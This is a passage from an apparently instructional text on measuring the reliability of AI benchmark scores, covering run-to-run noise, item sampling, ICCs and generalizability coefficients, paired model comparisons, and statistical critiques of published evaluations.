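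Suppose items are scored right or wrong, and the variance components are 0.01 for models, 0.08 for items, 0.05 for the model-by-item interaction and 0.06 for runs. With 100 items and one run, G is 0.90 and Φ is 0.84. G measures how reliably new items would reproduce the ranking of the models, and Φ measures how reliably they would reproduce the models' score levels. For the ranking in a rerun on the same 100 items, reliability is 0.95, because each model's particular strengths on those items would recur and count as part of its true score.

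The consistency ICC is the special case of the generalizability coefficient, G, in which runs are the only source of error. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeatedly asking models to recommend brands, replaced its original ICC with a generalizability analysis because a single ICC could not show whether an audit needed more repetitions, more models or both.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the method to five models on four safety benchmarks, with four kinds of scaffold (the software that manages a model's prompts and tools). G was 0.251, but with only five models, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the variance, so which model looked safest depended heavily on the benchmark. Leaving out the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, raised the estimate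 of G to 0.58.

Run noise is easier to estimate than the variance between models, because every item and run contributes to the noise estimate, but each model contributes only one value to the variance estimate. In Anand's data, the minimum detectable difference, which depends only on run noise, had a confidence interval of about ±7%. The confidence interval for the variance between models was wider than the estimate.

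### Keeping order or keeping a pattern

A correlation or an ICC needs objects that differ from one another. In the small table, the objects are models, and a high value means that the models keep their order between runs. An evaluator can also correlate a single model's item scores in one run with its item scores in another. A high value then means that the model keeps its pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Authors may report either number as "test-retest reliability", often without stating which one they used.

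Each model's profile can be stable across runs when the ranking of models is not, and vice versa. Suppose every chatbot scores about 90 for agreeableness and 30 for neuroticism on a personality test, give or take 2 points of noise between runs. Each chatbot's profile will repeat almost perfectly, with a correlation near 1, but a ranking of the chatbots by agreeableness could still be pure noise. Conversely, many items can flip in both directions between runs while the models' total scores keep their order.

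*RealBehavior* (2023), an early framework for giving language models personality tests, correlated each model's scores between runs and then averaged the correlations over models. Its coefficient therefore shows whether a model's pattern of scores repeats, not whether the test distinguishes between models. As printed, the formula includes each run's correlation with itself, which is always 1. With four runs, these self-correlations make up a quarter of the terms, so an average correlation of 0.6 between different runs would come out as 0.7.

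*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) explicitly takes a model's profile of preferences across outcomes as its object of measurement and reports no coefficient for the models alone.

### The spread of the things compared

In the small table, the same noise gave very different coefficients for the two groups. Anand measured this effect on real benchmarks. On a set of prompts chosen to separate systems, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores when the systems ranged from 2024 models to the current frontier, but 1.9% among ten frontier models. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the share fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. A coefficient from a leaderboard full of old and small models is therefore little help in judging whether the top two are in the right order.

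When the objects are items, the coefficient depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two agents 64 times on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. They computed an ICC across questions for each agent and argued that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also improves. They took the ICCs on the 26 hardest questions, 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, as evidence that GPT-5 was more consistent.

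The reported variances imply that GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-5, despite its lower ICC. The variance between runs was about 0.044 per question for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so GPT-4o would flip between right and wrong on about 9% of questions from one run to another, and GPT-5 on about 19%. GPT-4o got only 6.6% of answers right. It failed most questions every time, which made it very consistent but also lowered its ICC, because its scores varied little between questions. On the easiest questions, GPT-5 had the higher ICC and also flipped less, on about 11% of questions compared with 16% for GPT-4o.

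Their ICC also depended on the number of runs. GPT-4o's estimate on the hardest questions fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. They used the variance of the observed question averages as the variance between questions, but with two runs that figure still includes half the variance of the run noise. Subtracting σ_e² / k removes this bias, as the analysis-of-variance formulas above do.

A narrow spread may also explain the judges' low consistency with human experts on safety in Badawi and colleagues' study. It was 0.26 to 0.69, compared with 0.85 to 0.95 on how much guidance a reply gave. The experts' average safety ratings for the nine models all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, while their average guidance ratings ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. The judges' squared errors were smaller for safety (0.45 to 0.55) than for guidance (0.92 to 1.51). Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety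 may require expertise the judges lack. Testing whether the judges can recognize dangerous advice would require more replies that contain it.

Psychologists have found the same problem in people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed that tasks with robust effects can be poor at measuring individual differences. One such task is the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that when people differ little, the average effect is easier to detect but the task ranks them less reliably. Likewise, a bias that all language models share to the same degree would be easy to demonstrate but useless for ranking them.

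### Rankings, pass marks and single decisions

*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* shows how the right statistic depends on the use. GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each graded the same 996 science answers three times. GPT had a single-run ICC of 0.935 but exact agreement of only 0.361. The corresponding figures were 0.977 and 0.722 for DeepSeek, and 0.945 and 0.410 for Qianwen. Averaging GPT's three runs raised its ICC to 0.977, the same as a single DeepSeek run.

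Exact agreement was low partly because the scale was fine-grained. Each score was the average of five ratings from 0 to 4, so a one-point change in one rating was enough to break a match. When a score changed between runs, the average change was close to 0.4 points for all three models. DeepSeek was steadier mainly because its scores changed less often.

For ranking, the consistency ICC or G is the right choice, provided the evaluator computes it on the models or answers being compared. A study of which answers are better could use any of these three graders. If the ranking should also hold on new items, the evaluator has to count the model-by-item component as error. A Pearson correlation is adequate for two runs, but an ICC handles any number of runs.

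Comparing scores with a pass mark requires a measure of absolute agreement and an SEM in points. A model with a true score of 76 and an SEM of 1.5 would fall below a mark of 75 in about a quarter of runs, however high the reliability coefficient. A single SEM for all models is only approximate, because noise on right-or-wrong items is greatest when a model's chance of success is near 50%. The grading study shows why absolute agreement matters. The three graders ranked the answers similarly, with a consistency ICC of 0.903, but Qianwen gave scores 0.175 points lower than GPT's on average. With a pass mark of 3, Qianwen rejected half of the answers that the dataset labels correct, and GPT rejected 31%.

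For a single decision, such as one student's grade or whether to block one prompt, the flip rate is the most direct measure. Kappa is also useful when one outcome is rare. For graded scores, the average difference between runs shows how large a change to expect, which an ICC does not.

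## Measuring the stability of a whole-benchmark score

A benchmark score is usually an average over items, so its run noise depends on how much each item's outcome varies between runs and on the number of items. Item-level outcomes give a much more precise estimate of run noise than the totals from the same runs, though evaluators often use only the totals.

### Estimating run noise

The direct method is to take the standard deviation of the scores from k complete runs, which is imprecise when k is small.

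The item-level method starts from p̂_i, the share of runs in which the model gets item i right. For right-or-wrong items it has three steps:

1. For each item, calculate p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) × k/(k − 1), which estimates how much the item's outcome varies between runs.
2. Average this over all n items to get σ_run².
3. Divide by n and take the square root. The result, √(σ_run²/n), is the run noise of a single-run score.

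With two runs, σ_run² is half the flip rate. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both runs of 278 tasks, although 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. That flip rate gives the score a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which comparing the totals would have missed because they matched by coincidence.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared the two methods by simulating five runs of 100 items, each with a 50% chance of success. The noise-variance estimate had about 500 times less variance when it used item outcomes instead of run totals. In this example, the noise variance estimated from totals is typically off by about 70%, compared with about 3% when estimated from items.

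The item-level method assumes that items vary independently within a run. A server fault or a change of judge can raise or lower many item scores together, and then the totals vary more than the item-level estimate predicts. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, generated 50 answers to each of the 12,187 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For a Qwen model, the best and worst runs differed by 1.3 points, close to the gap of about 1.2 that the reported standard errors imply if items vary independently. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 10.0 points, while the standard errors imply about 1.0. Something probably disturbed whole runs of the Llama model. It's therefore worth computing the estimate from run totals too, even though the item-level one is more precise.

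If items are independent, the standard deviation between runs also cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 and n is the number of items. It reaches that limit only if every item has the same chance of success.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks, with the same model. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. This is above the limit of 4.7, though 23 runs cannot rule out a true value slightly below it. In the benchmark's grading software, a language model writes new grading criteria for each task on every run, and a model then applies them. Because the agents also started afresh each time, the experiment does not show how much of the noise came from the grading.

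### Splitting the variance

A claim about new items has to account for item-sampling noise as well as run noise, and a short derivation shows how the two combine.

Treat the n items as a random draw from a large pool. The model has some probability p_i of getting item i right, and across the pool these probabilities have an average of μ and a variance of σ_item². On any one run, the outcome of item i varies around p_i with variance p_i(1 − p_i), whose average over the pool is σ_run². Averaging k runs divides this second variance by k but does not change the p_i. Averaging over n items divides both by n:

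Var(score) = σ_item²/n + σ_run²/(n × k)

The first term is item-sampling noise and the second is run noise. For right-or-wrong items, the two components always have the same sum at a given accuracy. The average of p_i² is μ² + σ_item², so the average of p_i − p_i² is μ − μ² − σ_item². Rearranging gives:

σ_item² + σ_run² = μ(1 − μ)

The total noise in a single-run score therefore depends only on the accuracy and the number of items. The split determines how much of that noise reruns can remove.

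Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both components for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs each at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6%, with a σ_item² of 0.188 and a σ_run² of 0.055. Its standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Claim about | One run | Average of five runs | Unlimited runs |
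|---|---|---|---|
| These 99 problems | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| New problems of the same kind | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Treating the 495 answers (99 problems, five runs each) as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is wrong whether the claim is about new problems or about this fixed set. Zhou and colleagues found that, across models, intervals calculated this way were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

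Reruns added little precision to claims about new problems because about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. A higher temperature would probably increase the variation between runs, making reruns more useful.

Wang argues that the margin of error for most benchmarks has to include item-sampling noise, and criticizes Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals for including only run noise.

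### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, a hard set lowers both scores, and much of the item-sampling noise cancels out of the difference. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each item first:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose two models each answer the same 500 questions once. Both get the same 290 questions right and the same 105 wrong. Only model A gets another 60 right, and only model B gets the remaining 45 right. Model A scores 70% and model B scores 67%. The standard error of the 3-point difference is 2.9 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, but 2.0 points if we pair the answers by question. Pairing reduces the difference needed for statistical significance at the 5% level from 5.8 points to 4.0.

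Pairing does nothing about run noise. The two models' random draws are independent of each other, so their run noise adds up:

Var(A − B) = Var(p_A − p_B)/n + (σ_run,A² + σ_run,B²)/(n × k)

A paired comparison can reverse which kind of noise is larger. In the programming study, item-sampling variance was several times the run variance for each model, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. In a paired comparison of the two, run variance would exceed item-sampling variance if their success rates on individual problems had a correlation above about 0.75.

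With several runs, evaluators should average each model's results on an item before taking the difference between models. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains that counting every rerun as new evidence makes the p-value too small. In the 500-question example, the split of 60 to 45 gives a p-value of about 0.14. If both models gave the same answers in each of ten runs, the counts would be 600 to 450 and the p-value would fall to about 0.000004, even though the reruns added no information.

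### What Wang found across pairs of models

Wang applied paired comparison to every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all. This all-pairs method calculates the total noise in each pair's score difference and, when the models answered each question several times, also splits that noise into its two parts. The plots leave out pairs whose scores are too far apart for the result to be in doubt.

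On most benchmarks, the total noise was close to a simple function of accuracy:

SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n)

When two similar models are each run once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is thus about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the 500-question example, this rule gives 2.0 points. Readers can use it to judge a published comparison without the item-level data.

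Wang explains the rule with a statistical model in which the success rates on individual items, p_i, follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. Most items are then almost always right or almost always wrong. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) under this distribution is p(1 − p)/2, so half of a single score's variance is run noise. If two language models have the same success rate on every item, the difference between their scores has no item-sampling noise, and their run noise adds up to p(1 − p).

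Real pairs of models are not identical, but paired run noise was usually larger than paired item-sampling noise. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the item-sampling part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part. Averaging several runs can therefore make a paired comparison much more sensitive. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these approximate sizes for the smallest significant difference between typical models with about 50% accuracy:

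| Comparison | One run per model | Run noise averaged away |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

The gain can be larger when the models are closely related. In one experiment, Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. The difference between them on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 standard errors when each model answered each question once. Averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

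These results are consistent with the small benefit Zhou and colleagues found from rerunning. Their 14% figure applies to a single model's score, where item-sampling noise does not cancel. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which reduced run noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that run noise was larger than item-sampling noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same.

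The rule underestimates the noise on multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, because the models are mostly guessing independently. All the data come from tests of correctness, so the rule may not hold for safety ratings or questionnaire scores.

Averaging enough runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. With enough runs, the second model reliably scores higher, but if each model answered each question many times and took the majority answer, both would score 100%.

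### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and automated tests check each solution. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models on it, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures (zero and the developer's recommended setting). They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for agentic programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger model built for the same purpose. The table shows the average score and the standard deviation between runs, in percent.

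| Model and temperature | nano-agent scaffold | R2E-Gym scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points based on a single run of each system.

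The amount of noise is about what Wang's model predicts. From the 12 average scores, the model predicts a mean standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the measured mean is 1.3. The total score on this benchmark was no noisier than the number of tasks and the success rate would suggest, even though long agent tasks might be expected to be much noisier than ordinary questions because an early difference can affect every later step.

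Temperature zero did not reliably reduce the noise. The standard deviation rose in four of the six comparisons and stayed the same in two, although ten runs are too few to show that any of the increases is real. Rounding differences on the server still made the runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the first difference between two runs typically came at token 56 at temperature zero, compared with token 5 at a temperature of 1.0. Two Qwen runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

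Temperature zero did change the average score of DeepSWE-preview, which fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% with R2E-Gym. These drops are far larger than the run noise, and Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview is 10.5 points ahead of Qwen3-32B at the recommended temperatures but 3.1 points behind at zero. An evaluator who chose temperature zero for repeatability would have reached the opposite conclusion about the extra training without getting more stable scores.

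Setting the temperature to zero affects scores differently across models and benchmarks. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.2 points lower with greedy decoding (temperature zero) than with sampling on a set of reasoning puzzles, but 3.4 points higher on an instruction-following test.

### Whether rankings survive a rerun

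Whether two models swap ranks depends on the gap between their true scores as well as the noise. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and their true scores are 2 points apart, the weaker model will score higher in about 17% of single-run comparisons. With a gap of 5 points, this happens in about 1%.

Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, ran eight models three times on English and Spanish versions of 105 mathematics problems, with two styles of prompt and a temperature of 0.7. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings had at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs. The 12 rankings appear to come from three runs in each of the four combinations of language and prompt style.

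The 83% figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because eight models form 28 pairs and one swap in any pair was enough to count a ranking as unstable. Every significant difference between models stayed significant when the number of runs changed, so the swaps were probably between models with similar scores. However, the three-run ranking included the single run being compared with it, so single runs matched it more closely than they would match a ranking from new runs. The same overlap affects the finding that a second run removed about 83% of the swaps.

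Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues also report that the standard error fell by only 5% from one run to three, which they describe as roughly what independent runs would give. Averaging three independent runs should reduce run-to-run noise by 42%, so their figure is a poor guide to how much rerunning helps.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how well agents can speed up software. It ranked eight agents in each of three rounds and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Tau was between 0.79 and 0.86, which means that two or three of the 28 pairs of agents swapped order between any two rounds. The swaps were between third and fourth place and among fifth to seventh, so the first, second and last places never changed.

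### How quickly a safety audit settles

Safety scores often come from fewer items than accuracy scores, and a language model usually does the grading. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model plays a user who probes the target model over several turns, and another rates the conversation from 0 (critical failure) to 4 (safe response). The tool converts the ratings to a 0–100 scale. To test its stability, they ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times and measured how far the average of fewer runs was from the average of all ten. For ordinary safety-trained models, the mean deviation fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. Models whose refusals had been removed needed fewer runs, with deviations below 2 points from three runs onward.

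Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores are stable to within about one point after ten runs. The 0.9 figure doesn't support this, because nine of the ten runs in the reference are the same nine runs under test. If x is the score of the run left out and m is the ten-run average, the nine-run average differs from m by exactly (m − x)/9. For any measure, however noisy, the deviation at nine runs must therefore be one-ninth of the deviation at one run. Here that is 8.3/9, or 0.92.

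The 8.3 points at one run refer to the score of a single scenario. If the noise is roughly normal, this implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs, so the average of ten runs would have a standard error of about 3.5 points per scenario. If the scenarios also vary independently, the ten-run average over all eight would have a standard error of about 1.2 points.

A larger test in the same paper measured the noise of a whole audit directly. On 36 scenarios, the scores of two sizes of the Norwegian model Borealis had standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points between runs. With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so the larger model's lead of 1.4 points could easily be noise. The 4-billion-parameter Borealis led a Gemma model of the same size by 14.2 points, which is too large a difference to be noise.

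### Where run noise is very small

Some benchmark scores hardly vary between runs. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, gave three models 993 exam questions about Scrum, a method for organizing software teams. Over five runs, the standard deviations were between 0.10 and 0.58 points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests the use of particle physics software, had an average standard deviation of 1.3 points with only 28 tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that use a computer, 48 of 50 tasks got the same score in all five runs.

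The upper limit for independent items helps to explain these results. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Evaluation | Items | Runs | Standard deviation between runs | Limit for independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrum questions (Vilar and colleagues) | 993 | 5 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 500 | 10 | 0.7–1.8 | 1.7–2.2 |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | 28 | 5 | 1.3 on average | 7–9 |
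| *cua-speedrun* | 50 | 5 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| LiveMCPBench (Vaghasiya and colleagues) | 95 | 23 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The Scrum scores are stable mainly because there are many questions and the models get 90% to 97% of them right, which leaves little room for variation. The number of questions also matters within a single set of evaluations. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, almost 90% of scores varied by less than a point over three runs. The benchmark that varied most, by 3.1 points on average, had only 100 questions.

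*HEPToolBench* has few tasks, and scores on it are well below 100%, so its stability must come from the tasks themselves. Fixed rules score each answer and give partial credit, so an answer with a small mistake can still earn some credit. Most individual results were also the same from run to run. LiveMCPBench has more than three times as many tasks, but its pass-or-fail verdicts depend on criteria that change with every run.

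A small benchmark's score can drop in one run even when nearly all its tasks are stable. The *cua-speedrun* figures imply that four of the five runs had identical scores and that two tasks failed together in the fifth, which lowered its score by 4 points.

Low run noise does not make a score a more precise estimate of accuracy on new questions. Gemini 3 Flash got 97.5% of the Scrum questions right with one style of prompt. At that accuracy, the standard error of a single-run score for new questions of the same kind is about 0.5 points, even if every rerun gives the same answers.

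## Why reliability falls as scores cover fewer items

A benchmark score varies less between runs than the individual answers it averages, because changes on different items mostly cancel out. Fewer items cancel less, so a score on 50 questions varies more than a score on 500, even if individual answers are equally variable in both sets.

### How changes cancel out

A right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer scores 0. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, its average score on that item is p. The average of the squared score is also p, because 1 and 0 are their own squares. The variance between runs is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and is zero when p is 0 or 1.

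The score on n items is the sum of the item scores divided by n. If items vary independently, their variances add up in the sum, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

Var(score between runs) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / n² = [average of p_i(1 − p_i)] / n

Suppose the average of p(1 − p) is 0.10. Any two runs will then disagree on about 20% of the items, whatever the length of the test. The effect on the score depends heavily on length:

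| Items | Items that change between two runs | Typical net change | Standard deviation of one run's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 10 items (2.0 points) | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 10 | 3.2 items (6.3 points) | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 items (45 points) | 32 points |

On the 500-item test, each of the 100 changes is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so most of them cancel out. The typical net change is the square root of 100, or 10 items. With a single item, no other items can offset a change. The item's score stays the same in four out of five pairs of runs and moves by the full 100 points in the other one.

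The value of 0.10 is within the range of real tests. The standard errors that Zhang and colleagues report for one Qwen model imply an average of about 0.03 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 0.18 on a set of reasoning puzzles.

Very different sets of items can have the same average variance. If every item has a success rate of either 89% or 11%, the average variance is about 0.10 and each item's result changes in about 20% of reruns. If 60% of the items never change and the rest succeed half the time, the average is still 0.10 and the total score is just as noisy. The 32-point standard deviation for one item therefore reflects an average, and the standard deviation for a particular item can be anywhere from 0 to 50 points.

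### From run noise to reliability

To turn this noise into a reliability coefficient, suppose the variance of the models' overall ability is 0.0025, which is a standard deviation of 5 points. Let the variance be 0.05 for stable differences in how well each model does on particular items, and 0.10 for run noise. For one run of n items, the two reliabilities are:

Same items: (0.0025 + 0.05/n) / (0.0025 + 0.05/n + 0.10/n)

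New items: 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.05/n + 0.10/n)

| Items | Reliability on the same items | Reliability on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The two columns differ only in how they treat the item-specific variance of 0.05, which counts as signal when rerunning the same items and as noise when generalizing to new ones. Averaging over 500 items reduces this variance to 0.0001, much less than the 0.0025 variance in overall ability. On one item, it is 20 times the variance in ability, so almost everything repeatable about a single-item score is specific to that item.

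Rerunning a test widens the gap between its reliability on the same items and its reliability on new items. Ten runs of the 50-item test have the same run noise as one run of the 500-item test, and they raise reliability on the same items to 0.95. Reliability on new items reaches only 0.68, compared with 0.89 for the 500-item test. With unlimited reruns of a single item, reliability would be 1 on that item and 0.05 on a new one.

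The same gap appears in tests of people. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (Lee, 2026) cites an analysis of data from eight studies in which ignoring differences on particular items overstated reliability by a median of 0.04 and a mean of 0.09.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability ρ, a test n times as long has reliability:

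ρ_n = nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In the worked example, one item has a reliability of 0.0025/0.1525, or 0.0164, for claims about new items. With 50 items, reliability rises to 0.82/1.80, or 0.45, and with 500 it rises to 8.20/9.18, or 0.89. These values match the new-items column because both calculations keep the variance in ability fixed and divide all the error variance by the number of items.

Each further gain in reliability needs more items than the last. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a 50-item test with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200. The result also depends on how reliable a single answer is. In the textbook's simulated benchmark, a single answer has a reliability of about 0.09, which gives 0.91 for 100 items under the formula. The worked example reaches only 0.63 with 100 items because its models are closer in ability.

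The formula does not reproduce the same-items column. Starting from 0.34, it gives 0.96 for n = 50, but the table shows 0.64. The 0.96 is the reliability of the average of 50 runs of one item, and *Measured or Real?* (2026) uses the formula this way for averages of repeated measurements. Averaging 50 different items instead also averages out the models' strengths on particular items, which removes some of the signal along with the noise.

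Spearman-Brown assumes that added items are parallel to the existing ones, meaning they measure the same ability equally well and have equally large errors, and that errors on different items are independent. Real tests seldom meet these conditions fully. Lee computed reliability for 889 sets of human answers to tests and questionnaires. Across the datasets, a test twice as long had 77% to 79% of the unreliability (1 minus reliability). At that rate, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.80 would raise its reliability to about 0.84. The formula predicts a rise to 0.89, which would cut unreliability to 56% of its former value.

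This comparison is between different tests, so it doesn't show the effect of lengthening one of them. Lee suggests that longer tests tend to cover more varied content. The same may be true of AI benchmarks that grow by adding new subjects.

Related questions also add less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For a claim about new passages, the 9,622 questions therefore gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages, allowing for the shared problems raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

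### Seed variance on short mathematics tests

Mathematics competitions are a good check on the effect of test length, because researchers often run the same model on both very short and much longer tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran many small models on six such tests, with a new random seed for each run. Ten of the models are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and nine versions of it trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

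The table shows the typical standard deviation between runs for these ten models, calculated as the square root of their average variance. The last column adjusts the AIME'24 figure only for the number of problems. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gives the sizes of Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Test | Problems | Runs per model | Standard deviation, points | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
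| AIME'24 | 30 | 10 | 5.4 | – |
| AIME'25 | 30 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| AMC'23 | 40 | 10 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Minerva | 272 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The number of items alone predicts most of the difference in noise between the tests, even though they differ in difficulty. MATH500 is also easy for these models, which reduces its noise further: they get about 86% of it right.

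Hochlehnert and colleagues say the standard deviations range from 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent noise on 30 problems cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and their table lists none above 9.0.

A standard deviation of 5.4 points is large compared with the improvements researchers try to detect. If two equally good models are each run once on AIME'24, the second will score at least 5 points higher than the first about a quarter of the time. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests, most of the reinforcement-learning versions showed no significant gain over the original model, though one, DeepScaleR, was clearly better across the tests.

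One recommendation is to run a test as small as AIME'24, which has 30 problems, at least ten times. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to about 1.7 points if the claim is only about those 30 problems. If the claim is about new competition problems, the standard error is still more than 6 points.

That wider margin affects Hochlehnert and colleagues' conclusion that lower scores on AIME'25 than on AIME'24 suggest reinforcement learning had overfitted the models to the older problems. In this group, the nine trained versions dropped by 7.2 points on average, but the original model also dropped by 6.4. A harder set of 30 problems would explain most of the decline. The evidence of overfitting is stronger for some models outside the group, such as Oat-Zero-7B, which dropped by 19.2 points, compared with 12.0 for the model it was trained from.

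Newer studies have found similar noise. In *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), standard deviations over eight runs were below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on the science test GPQA and below 0.5 on the other benchmarks.

Averaging several short tests improves reliability in the same way as adding items. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B four competition tests under three seeds, with eight answers to each problem. Accuracy on the individual tests differed by 2.5 to 6.7 points between the best and worst seeds, but the average over all four differed by only 1.3. On one test, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts ranged from 33.3% to 50.0% across seeds. This measure reduces the eight answers to a single yes or no, so it loses much of the benefit of averaging them.

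*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) generated 512 answers to each AIME'25 problem with the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and resampled them to see how scores would vary with fewer answers. Averages of 16 answers per problem still spread over several points, so its main results use 128. The 5.0-point standard deviation in the table implies a similar spread, with the middle 95% of scores spanning about 5 points at 16 answers per problem and 1.7 points at 128.

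Tests with the same name can differ in length. Hochlehnert and colleagues used a version of AMC'23 with 40 problems, while the version in *Stepwise Think-Critique* has 83. If the problems are otherwise similar, scores on the longer version should have about 30% less run noise.

### Items that hardly vary

A short test can be very repeatable if the model nearly always gets the same result on each item. In the *cua-speedrun* experiment, only two of the 50 tasks changed outcome, each once in five runs, so the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.008. If the run noise in the worked example were 0.008 instead of 0.10, a single item would have a reliability of 0.87 on reruns, but still only 0.04 for new items.

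Setting the temperature to zero can produce this kind of repeatability without making a test more informative. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which a model's success rates at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The run variance is 1/6 and the variance between items is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets the same half of the items right on every run. The run variance falls to zero, but the variance between items rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

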